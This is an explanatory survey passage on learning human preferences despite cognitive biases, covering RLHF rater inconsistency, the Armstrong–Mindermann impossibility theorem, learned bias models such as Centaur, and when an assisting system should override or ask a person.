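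In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model. A filter for consistency could favor strict raters over thoughtful ones, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 is very consistent. Similarly, a filter for bias could remove people who have good reasons for choices that look biased.

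Developers also shape raters' answers by telling them what "good" behavior means, and then filter out or average away disagreement, as D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*. They conclude that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research, including in how it defines the population whose views it is supposed to represent. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. As of 2026, no open model had fully open human preference data, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

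Strain on raters may also bias their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose that 20% of picks come from strained raters, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0 to 0.12. With τ = 0.1, this more than triples the odds that the trained model gives the comforting answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the average would still be shifted.

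This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes how raters compare chatbot answers. Companies may also make chatbots warmer on purpose. But if the hypothesis is right, a judge of cognitive bias would probably miss the problem, because it is sensible to prefer an answer that comforts someone in distress. Shortening raters' shifts would then do more good than using such a judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for comforting answers will grow with the time she has spent on disturbing material, but testing this requires records of individual raters that companies keep private.

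## Learning the bias model from data

A preference learner that looks only for textbook biases will miss any other error, and it can mistake an unusual but sensible choice for one of those biases. A designer could instead have the learner use data to infer the reward function together with a model of how people turn values into actions. Nobody would then have to decide in advance whether people discount hyperbolically or overrate their chances.

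Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behavior is compatible with any values, so every method of learning the bias model from behavior needs some additional assumption.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann write the behavior model, or planner, as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy π. They assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best behavioral data it could have. The learner then has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

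The proof takes one step. Let R be any reward function, such as one that values only time spent in traffic, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) explains the behavior perfectly.

A planner that ignores rewards is absurd, but it predicts Alice's walk to the donut store exactly as well as the true planner does. All four pairs in the table fit her walk equally well.

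| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes this walk whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Always takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step Alice took, 0 for any other | Copy her walk |
| Always takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step Alice took, 0 for any other | Avoid every step she took |
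| Does what Alice would do if her values were reversed | The reverse of Alice's true values | Whatever is worst for her |

Watching Alice in other towns wouldn't help, because each pair extends to any new situation. A helper could also do a lot of damage, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

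When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this rule favors the wrong pairs.

If a pair fits, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the behavior, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into one of the first three pairs in the table. For example, "do π whatever the rewards are" is hardly longer than "do π". These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

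The fourth pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The rule already fails here, because a learner that can't tell Alice's values from their opposite has learned nothing useful about them. The argument holds in a reasonable programming language, though a language designed for the purpose could make the true pair artificially short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, which the behavior doesn't reveal. For anchoring, for instance, it would have to account for why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

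Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. The theorem doesn't require these assumptions to be elaborate. Assuming that people are more often right than wrong would already exclude the third and fourth pairs in many settings.

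### A planner made from a neural network

Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions of this kind. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map of a grid and a reward for each square, and returns a probability for every move. It repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbors. The network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any input or weight would change the predicted moves. The program can therefore keep the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the predicted moves match the person's, or keep the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until they explain the person's moves.

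Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Algorithm 1 also assumes that the researchers know the person's rewards in some of these environments. It uses those environments to train a planner, a neural network that models how the person plans, and then uses the planner to infer the rewards in the rest. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

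Shah and colleagues tested these algorithms on twelve simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six agents always chose what seemed best to them: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, and an overconfident and an underconfident agent, both of which misjudged how often their moves would succeed. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. Each algorithm received 8,000 examples, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

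Each score below is the reward a perfect planner earns by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of what it could earn by following the true ones. For the two fixed assumptions, the researchers trained the same network on simulated optimal or noisy agents.

| Agent | Assuming optimality | Assuming noise | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
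| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident agent | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident agent with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

Learning looks better on average than it does in most of the individual results. Assuming optimality fails mainly on noisy agents, while assuming noise does worst on agents without noise. A designer who knew only whether each agent was noisy, and chose the fixed assumption accordingly, would average 85.7%, less than one point below Algorithm 2 and about four points below Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1 gains most on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scores over 20 points more than either fixed assumption. On the overconfident agents, with or without noise, it does worse than the better fixed assumption.

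Wrong models can also do fairly well on this test. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works because the agent eventually reaches the best square, and the learner only needs to find that square. A helper that had to weigh the risk of a ditch against 20 minutes of driving would also need to know how large the rewards are.

The network itself was the biggest limitation. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the score for the optimal agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact planner also scored 97.5% for the overconfident agent, even though it wrongly assumed that agent was optimal. With noise added, its score fell to 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

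### Better predictions and worthless rewards

Algorithm 2 depends heavily on starting from an optimal planner. Without that start, its average score dropped to 2.6%. It scored the same for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the agents' behavior.

The version without the optimal start was nevertheless the best at predicting behavior. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and checked how often each method predicted the agents' next moves. For the overconfident agent, this version was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the full Algorithm 2. The exact planner was right only 25.9% of the time, but it recovered 97.5% of the reward. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because several moves are often equally good, and a method is marked wrong if it predicts one the agent didn't make. Still, a designer who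 chose the method with the best predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless, which the impossibility result shows can happen.

### From behavior straight to rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, the way an image classifier learns to predict labels from pictures. The network doesn't need to represent how the person plans. Like Algorithm 1, the method needs training tasks with known rewards.

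On the same grids, with 5,000 training tasks, this method came close to the maximum score for all twelve agents and matched or beat Algorithm 1 every time. Schwarzer and colleagues think it did well because it doesn't have to approximate a planner and then work backwards through it. So the technical obstacle that limited the 2019 experiments no longer seems decisive, at least on small grids.

The method can also interpret behavior that would be useless to copy. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached toward an object's goal position without picking anything up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures, and a second program trained on those rewards learned to move the object. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means the object is as far from the goal as when it started and 1 means it is at the goal. A program trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard imitation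 methods scored zero or less.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training, the predicted rewards approach the average of all the rewards the person might have, each weighted by its probability given the person's behavior. Planning with this average earns the highest expected reward possible from the same information. The proof covers any kind of behavior and contains no reference to hyperbolic discounting or any other bias.

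The proof requires the people the learner serves to come from the same distribution as the people it trained on. The two groups have to behave alike, and a given behavior has to indicate the same values equally often in both. If refusing to wait usually meant impatience during training but usually means doubt afterwards, the guarantee no longer applies.

The method also needs a lot of labeled training data. In a version of the object-moving task where the demonstrations were deliberately misleading, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labeled situations for each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labeled situations for each. The labels were easy to produce in simulation because the researchers wrote the reward functions. For real people, somebody would have to find out what they valued in each situation, which is the problem the learner was supposed to solve.

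### Fitting only the noise

A designer with too little data to learn a whole planner can estimate a single parameter instead. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) keep the Boltzmann formula and estimate only β, the person's reliability. They give the person a goal, such as reaching squares of a certain color, and observe how well the person pursues it. The learner then uses this β to infer goals it doesn't know. In the simulations, 20 pieces of feedback on four known goals were enough to estimate β.

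They found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. Suppose someone prefers tea by one unit but once picks coffee by mistake. At β = 1, that choice is 2.7 times as likely if she prefers coffee by one unit as if she prefers tea by one unit. At β = 5, it is 148 times as likely. If the learner began with even odds, that one mistake would make it 73% sure of the wrong preference at β = 1 and more than 99% sure at β = 5. If the person never makes mistakes, a low β still leaves the true rewards among the best explanations, though the learner is less sure of them.

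Estimating β could help even when the simulated people were biased and their errors didn't follow the Boltzmann formula. It did better than the usual default of β = 1 for people who discounted the future too steeply, but it made no difference for optimists, who overrated the probability of good outcomes. The β that best fitted an optimist varied with the goal, so an estimate from one goal was a poor guide to another.

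A good fit didn't guarantee accurate inference about goals either. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann formula matched the behavior almost perfectly and the estimates of β were stable, but the learner still did worse than one given the correct bias model. Many different goals explained the behavior about equally well.

In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations they gave with slippery controls. Fitting β mattered little when the users only compared two routes, since they made few mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a known goal into someone's head. People can easily pretend to want the blue squares, but they may not pursue an assigned goal with the same impatience or fear of loss as one of their own.

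### Where the known values come from

The largest collections of human choices come from experiments with simple rules. For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), researchers collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. After each choice, a program drew a result from the selected gamble and added it to the participant's total, so participants had little reason to doubt that they would receive what they won. Because the experimenter knows what each option pays, such data are ideal for measuring errors, but they also exclude most of the sensible reasons people can have for choices that look like errors.

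Suppose a learner is trained on people's choices between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, with payment guaranteed. If nobody needs the cash today and the designer labels $110 as the better outcome, the learner will learn, without any formula for discounting, that people who take the $100 would be $10 better off waiting. A test on new participants in the same laboratory would confirm this.

The designer then releases a helper that makes people wait whenever they reach for the $100. Outside the laboratory, some of them are doubting a stranger's promise, and for the doubter from the earlier example, $110 tomorrow has an expected value of only $91.67. If 30% of the people who take the $100 are impatient and 70% have well-founded doubts, the helper changes their average payoff by

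0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $8.33 = −$2.83

It helps on average only if more than 45% of them are impatient. The learner correctly infers that everybody wants the larger sum, but it wrongly treats every refusal to wait as an error, because every refusal in its training data was one. Hard-coding hyperbolic discounting would have led to the same mistake with much less data.

Better training data could prevent this. If the experiment included unreliable promises and asked people again on day 30, the learner could discover, without needing labels for the two groups, that some people keep to their plans and others don't. This is an advantage of learning over hard-coding, because the designer only has to include the right situations, not think of the right equation. But she still has to suspect that reliability matters, or she won't vary it in the experiment.

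Overconfidence is easier to learn in some ways, because quizzes have answer keys. A flexible learner trained on both easy and hard quizzes could represent the reversal that Moore and Healy found between them. Overconfidence in driving is harder to learn. In a driving simulator, the experimenters set the chance of a skid, so a driver who disagrees with them is wrong. A learner trained there has no examples of drivers who know about a salt truck, so it would probably treat a driver who does as overconfident.

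The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues give reason for caution about this kind of transfer. For the simulated optimists, an estimate could go wrong when only the goal changed and the grid stayed the same, and moving from a quiz or a simulator to a real road is a much larger change.

The designer's choice of labels determines whether the learner treats loss aversion as a bias. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100. If the designer labels outcomes by their dollar value, the refusal is an error that costs $5 on average, and the learner will treat loss aversion as a bias however much data it receives. If she labels them by how good or bad people say they would feel, the same refusal may be correct. Both learners could fit their training data perfectly. The normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary is still present in the labels, but it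 is harder to notice there than a λ of 2.25 in the code.

### Ten million choices

Predicting what people will choose is a separate problem, and it has become much easier. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a program that predicts choices a forward model and one that infers values from choices an inverse model. It reports that fairly generic machine learning, trained on only 210 pairs of gambles, beat psychological theories in a competition to predict which gambles people would choose. It predicts that the best forward models will combine large datasets with psychological theory.

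*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the most ambitious forward model. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training rewarded it only for predicting those choices. When tested on participants who were not in its training data, it gave their actual choices an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialized models from psychology, including one based on prospect theory. It outperformed the specialized models in all but one experiment.

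Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments unlike those in its training data. One was a gambling game with three options, whereas the closest games it was trained on had two. Centaur assigned people's choices a probability of about 66%, while a specialized model fitted to the two-option game assigned them 38%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that learned predictions can transfer between laboratory tasks, and that hand-built models may transfer badly.

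None of this identifies what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even when the learner can predict the person perfectly. A flawless Centaur would predict that Alice will stop for a donut, but that prediction would fit all four explanations in the table equally well.

Centaur might still be useful as a planner. Many of its training transcripts state how many points each choice earned, so it was trained on people's responses to known rewards, as in Algorithm 1. A designer could infer a person's values by describing several possible sets of values in the prompt and checking which one makes the person's actual choices most likely. This would work only if Centaur's predictions depend on the values described in the prompt.

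*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that it can. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur performed best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Given that order, Centaur should have answered J every time, but it still predicted human choices better than the specialized models did. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when given only the person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as how often people repeat themselves.

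The evidence is less damaging than this suggests. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions on every task, so it does use them. The record of earlier rounds also often reveals what the task is, and Centaur may be right to ignore a strange instruction when predicting people who never received it. But to the extent that it relies on learned patterns of behavior instead of the instructions, changing the values in the prompt will have little effect on its predictions. In the extreme case, it would be the first planner in the table, which returns the same behavior whatever the rewards are.

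Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step toward a model of behavior "*sans* cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit mechanism for the planning it reproduces. Science (2025) reported that critics had found that Centaur recalled more digits and reacted faster than any human could. These objections matter to psychologists who want a theory of the mind. A preference learner could use a model without humanlike machinery if the model's predictions responded correctly to changes in values, but Centaur's superhuman memory suggests that its predictions may fail outside the training data.

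For now, Centaur may be most useful for finding faults in simpler models. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler rule didn't. Under that rule, people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. In the cases it missed, people had followed a better expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule to a weighted mix of both strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand.

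A designer could check a hard-coded bias in the same way, by looking for choices that a large predictive model predicts correctly but the bias model does not. This check might well have exposed the error in using a fixed λ of 2.25 for people who accept a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12. If the data contain only the first day's answers from the person who doubts a promise, the check would not expose the error about her, because hyperbolic discounting predicts those answers perfectly.

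## Keeping several explanations open

A person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be impatient, or she may doubt the promise. A learner can give each explanation a probability and revise the probabilities as she makes more choices. Evans and colleagues did this with their menu of agent types. They wrote each agent as a short program, so a designer could easily add other kinds of imperfect planning. Their agents can also be unsure about a fact, such as whether a shop is open, and learn from what they see. A designer could treat the reliability of a promise as another such fact.

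With two explanations, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of bias after a choice = odds before × P(choice | bias) / P(choice | doubt)

Suppose that a person of either type gives the answer her type predicts 90% of the time and slips otherwise. On the first day, both explanations predict that she will take the $100 today and plan to wait on day 30. The probability of this pair of answers is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that starts at 80% stays at 80%, even after a thousand people have answered. Since its conclusion is just the designer's prior, the designer should at least base that prior on the circumstances. For example, doubt is a better explanation when a stranger promises the money than when a bank does.

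The day-30 choice distinguishes the two explanations, because the hyperbolic discounter takes the $100 and the doubter waits. If the person waits, even odds become 9 to 1 in favor of doubt. A learner that begins 99% sure of the bias drops to 92% after one such wait, 55% after a second and 12% after a third, while a learner with the bias hard-coded remains certain of it.

### When the right explanation is missing

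Waiting on day 30 can count as evidence of doubt only if the learner includes doubt among its possible explanations. The table compares two learners. Both include a hyperbolic discounter and a patient person who trusts the promise and takes the $100 only by accident. Only one also includes a person who doubts the promise. The person being observed takes the $100 on the first day, plans to wait on day 30, and waits when that day comes.

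| Menu | Explanation | At the start | After the first day | After day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With doubt | Hyperbolic discounter | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| With doubt | Doubter | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| With doubt | Patient person | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Without doubt | Hyperbolic discounter | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Without doubt | Patient person | 50% | 10% | 50% |

After the first day, the learner whose menu leaves out doubt assigns 90% probability to hyperbolic discounting, since a patient person would have taken the $100 only by accident. On day 30 she waits, which a hyperbolic discounter would have done only by accident. The learner ends up assigning equal probability to two wrong explanations, each of which treats one of her three answers as a slip. If it also estimated how often she slips, it would infer that she is careless, although she made no mistakes.

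A designer might notice that an explanation is missing because the available ones fit poorly. The three answers have a probability of 0.73 if the person is a doubter, but only 0.08 under the best explanation on the shorter menu. If many people's answers look this unlikely, the menu probably lacks a type. Finding that type may also help more than measuring the existing ones precisely, since Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often led to much better inferences than assuming plain noise.

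A menu of explanations can fit the data very well without including the true one. In one simulation by Heidhues and Strack, the analyst assumes the wrong distribution of costs and infers a bias that isn't there. The true explanation fits better than the best wrong one by less than 0.00002 units of log-likelihood per person. Even if the analyst added it to the menu and observed 100,000 people, the data would favor it by odds of less than 8 to 1. More data of the same kind can even make the estimates worse. In a variant where the person has a mild bias and gives the future 0.9 of its proper weight, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the analyst observes more periods.

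### Which choices reveal present bias?

Real tasks often have several deadlines, but even these may not reveal whether a person is present-biased. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulate people paying a parking ticket with penalties of $20 for missing each of three deadlines, on days 20, 40 and 60. Paying is more trouble on some days than on others. An unbiased person whose trouble ranges from 0 to 1,485 pays at almost the same rate each day as a naive, present-biased person whose trouble only goes up to 1,090, because the biased person exaggerates today's trouble but has less of it. Enough data would separate the two patterns in principle, but Heffetz and colleagues conclude that the differences are too small to be useful in practice.

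They add another explanation, forgetting, which the debate about procrastination tends to leave out. Forgetting can produce patterns that no one with a perfect memory would show, so it should be easier to detect, though they suspect that real data sets rarely vary enough. It also calls for different help, because a forgetful person needs only a reminder. A reminder does little harm to someone who is waiting for a quiet day, so a helper can send one without knowing which explanation is right.

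Some behavior would count against every explanation the learner is considering. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the cost of doing a task comes from the same distribution every day, then with or without present bias, a person's chance of finishing, given that she hasn't finished yet, never falls as a single deadline approaches. If her chance does fall, the learner needs another explanation, such as forgetting or a busy week. The test works less well on groups. If some people always finish on the first day and the rest always wait until the last, the group's finishing rate drops to zero in between, although nobody's own chance ever fell.

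They also find that refusing a commitment is weaker evidence of self-control than it seems. In the same setting, even a person who knows about her present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave her fewer chances of an easy day. A learner would therefore be wrong to treat her refusal as proof of self-control.

Asking people what they would pay to keep waiting is more informative. For example, the analyst could ask how much a person would pay to have somebody else file her tax return immediately. As the days run out, the value of waiting falls quickly if she is waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if she is impatient.

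The most direct method is to ask again when the moment arrives, as on day 30. *Temptation* (2024) does this with a gap of two days. Participants choose on Monday between the coming Wednesday and the Wednesday after, and choose again when the first Wednesday comes. Earlier research with similar tasks suggests that two days capture most of present bias, and a longer gap would cause more people to drop out. But two days would be too short for the $100 and $110. With k = 0.2, both the hyperbolic discounter and the doubter would plan to take the earlier payment if it were two days away, and both would then take it. Neither plans to wait unless the earlier payment is more than five days away, so a longer gap is needed to see which of them keeps to that plan.

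### Inferring beliefs along with values

Doubt is a belief about the world, so a learner that allows for it has to infer beliefs and values together. Rawat and Rust describe this as the general aim of structural econometrics, which tries to recover people's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. But a low discount factor can produce exactly the same choices as a belief that the reward may be lost.

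The difference matters when circumstances change. If a helper guarantees the payment, the doubter no longer has a reason to hurry, but the impatient person still does. Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem on a national scale. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists had few past changes to study. A team led by Gillingham therefore estimated what car owners value, and used this to predict that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce pollution.

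Most of the economists' models assume that people are consistent over time, as Heidhues and Strack point out, so these models can't detect present bias. They will explain Alice's donut by her tastes or beliefs even when present bias is the cause, which is the opposite error to hard-coding hyperbolic discounting.

Researchers have built several learners that attribute odd behavior to mistaken beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) assumes that people act almost optimally given what they think their actions will do. Its method estimates those beliefs from behavior. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this made it more accurate at inferring people's intentions, and it could then help people carry them out. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers the beliefs of a simulated animal foraging for food. The paper suggests that its method could also detect superstitions,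 such as a belief that two unrelated food sources rise and fall together.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes odd behavior to imperfect memory and infers how well a person remembers. It assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works, which the paper lists as a limitation. This assumption fails when the driver knows about the salt truck and the learner doesn't. The learner might then conclude that she has forgotten about the ice.

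Knowing what an agent wants doesn't always reveal what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents whose successes and failures an observer can see. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients, and the hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about blood pressure fit everything the AI has done so far, but they lead it to prefer opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new situation was common in the old data. Similarly, a person's first-day answers fit more than one explanation, and those explanations lead to different predictions about day 30.

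### People who are still finding out what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Someone who has just joined a streaming service may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A learner that assumes her tastes are already settled will treat her early choices as preferences or noise.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer from such a person. It first assumes only that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks toward zero over time. The observer can then simply assume that whatever she chose last is what she likes best. Over time, this rule does almost as well as she does.

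But they prove that no method can reliably recover the rest of her values. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can't stand them. The difference matters if thrillers cost $3 more, because a helper should then switch her to comedies if she values them only $1 less, but not if she values them $8 less.

The observer can learn more about the person's values if the person keeps making random errors than if she learns to choose perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula and whose estimates of her own tastes become accurate over time. She picks a genre she likes almost as much as thrillers more often than one she hates, so the observer can count how often she picks each genre and get increasingly accurate values for all of them.

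### When should an unsure helper step in?

A learner may still be unsure when its helper has to act. Let p be the probability that the person is biased, G what she gains from being overruled if she is, and L what she loses if she isn't. Overruling her helps on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

For the $100 and $110, G is $10 and L is $8.33, so the threshold is 8.33/18.33, or about 0.45. Even odds are above that threshold, so the helper should make her wait, but the average gain is only 83 cents.

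The relevant probability, p, is smaller than the probability that she discounts hyperbolically, because she may regard her impatience as part of what she values. In that case, waiting also costs her $8.33. If the learner is 70% sure that she discounts hyperbolically and 60% sure that, if she does, she would disown the impatience, then p is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the helper should leave her alone.

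Usually the helper has more than two options. It can ask her whether she expects the $110 to arrive, and make her wait only if she says yes. Suppose her answer correctly identifies her type 80% of the time. Or it can make waiting the default and let her cancel, which takes a dollar's worth of effort. Suppose every doubter cancels and half of the impatient people do.

| What the helper does | If she is impatient | If she doubts the promise | Average at even odds |
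|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Makes her wait | +$10 | −$8.33 | +$0.83 |
| Asks first | +$8 | −$1.67 | +$3.17 |
| Makes waiting the default | +$4.50 | −$1 | +$1.75 |

Asking is the best of these options if the question costs her less than $1.42 in time and annoyance, but it depends on honest and accurate answers. An impatient person might claim to doubt the promise because that sounds better than admitting that she can't wait. If the answers were right less than 55% of the time, the helper would do better to ignore them.

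The default is useful when the helper can't ask. Because it costs a wrongly classified person only a dollar, it is worth using whenever p is above 18%. Forcing her to wait is better only when p is above 57%. The default also lets the helper learn about her. If she cancels, the probability that she is impatient falls from 50% to 33%, but the helper would learn nothing by forcing her to wait.

These numbers depend on the helper considering the right explanations. A learner that didn't include doubt among its possible explanations would put p at 90% after the first day and have no reason to ask.

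### Letting people take a choice back

Asking the person can also help settle whether a choice was a mistake. Under one test, called reflective endorsement, a choice is a mistake if she would take it back once she understood what it implied.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, applied this test to 110 participants, mostly students. They first offered participants rules for choosing between lotteries, and participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves. One rule was that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. About 85% accepted each of the six standard rules, compared with about 10% for rules that reversed them, so participants weren't just accepting every rule.

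The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had accepted. For example, someone might pick a 20% chance of $10 from three lotteries, then switch to a 40% chance of $6 after a lottery she hadn't chosen was removed. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants the rule and their choices side by side, and let them change either, both or neither. The table shows how participants responded to each violation. A few responses fit none of the three columns.

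| Rule | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unwanted option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing both options with the same lottery changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of winning more | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

People were much more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, which suggests that many of the choices were mistakes by their own standards. But some people may follow whatever rule is on the screen. Among those who resolved a conflict with one of the reversed rules, 36% changed their choices to fit it, compared with 79% for the standard rules.

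The person who abandons her plan on day 30 because the $100 is now certain breaks the rule about mixing, since her choice that day is just the earlier one without the large chance of getting nothing. In nearly half of such conflicts in the experiment, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. A helper that asked her to reflect might therefore get no usable answer.

Two later papers weaken the original conclusion. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and ran a replication with 451 participants that focused on the rule about unwanted options. They found good evidence that people regard violations of that rule and the one about A, B and C as mistakes, but did not find such evidence for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when somebody points them out.

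In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the absurd reversed rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also chose lotteries where people might have a reason to break the rules. In one pair, lottery A has the same chance of €30 as lottery B and a slightly better chance of €9, so the rules favor A. But there is a 20% chance that A will pay nothing when B would have paid €30, and someone who hates such regret may prefer B. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

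The results differ partly because the experiments used different lotteries and different definitions, so neither gives a general rate of human error. They do give a preference learner reason to ask about the particular choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that their method could also test rules about consistency over time. On the first day, a helper could ask the person whether it should hold her to her plan on day 30. Alice might agree, while a doubter would presumably agree only if she could still change her mind after bad news.

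### Cake at the front of the counter

Reflective endorsement is attractive mainly because it uses the person's own standards. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, wrote in 1954 about changing his mind: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." A theory of rational choice often can't identify the error by itself. For example, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences but leaves the person to decide which one to change.

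Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have a true preference to discover. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. A manager who wants to give Joe what he "really" prefers might ask what he would choose with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. This improved Joe knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But those facts may not determine which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. He makes no error of reasoning if he follows that feeling, so his choice can still depend on which food is in front.

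This objection is serious for a helper that calculates what an ideal version of the person would want, but less so for one that asks the actual person and records which choices she takes back. The second helper doesn't need to assume that there is an error-free chooser inside her. But her reflections may also depend on the circumstances. Someone who reconsiders her snack order in the late afternoon is hungry at the time, and the experiments on lotteries suggest that even the design of a revision screen can affect what people revise. If her answer keeps changing with the setting, the helper has no good evidence of a mistake and shouldn't overrule her.

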